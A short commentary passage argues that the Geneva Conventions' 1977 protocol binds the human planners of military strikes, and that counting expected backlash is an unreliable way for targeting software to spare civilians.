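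As Drinkall sets out, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to direct attacks only at military objectives and to take all feasible precautions. It forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply even if nobody is forecast to retaliate. They bind the people who plan and approve the strike, since software cannot owe a legal duty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) says the ministry's obligations are not "aspirational or discretionary".

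A lawful strike can still be a strategic mistake. An army could apply the legal limits first, then use expected backlash only to remove strikes from the lawful list. Arguments from self-interest may also persuade a commander who is impatient with legal advice.

But self-interest is an unreliable protection for civilians, because it depends on evidence that may change. If Mukaigawara and colleagues are right that harming civilians made no detectable difference to insurgent attacks in Iraq, software that counted only those attacks would give almost no weight to sparing civilians there, even though the legal duty to spare them would be the same.
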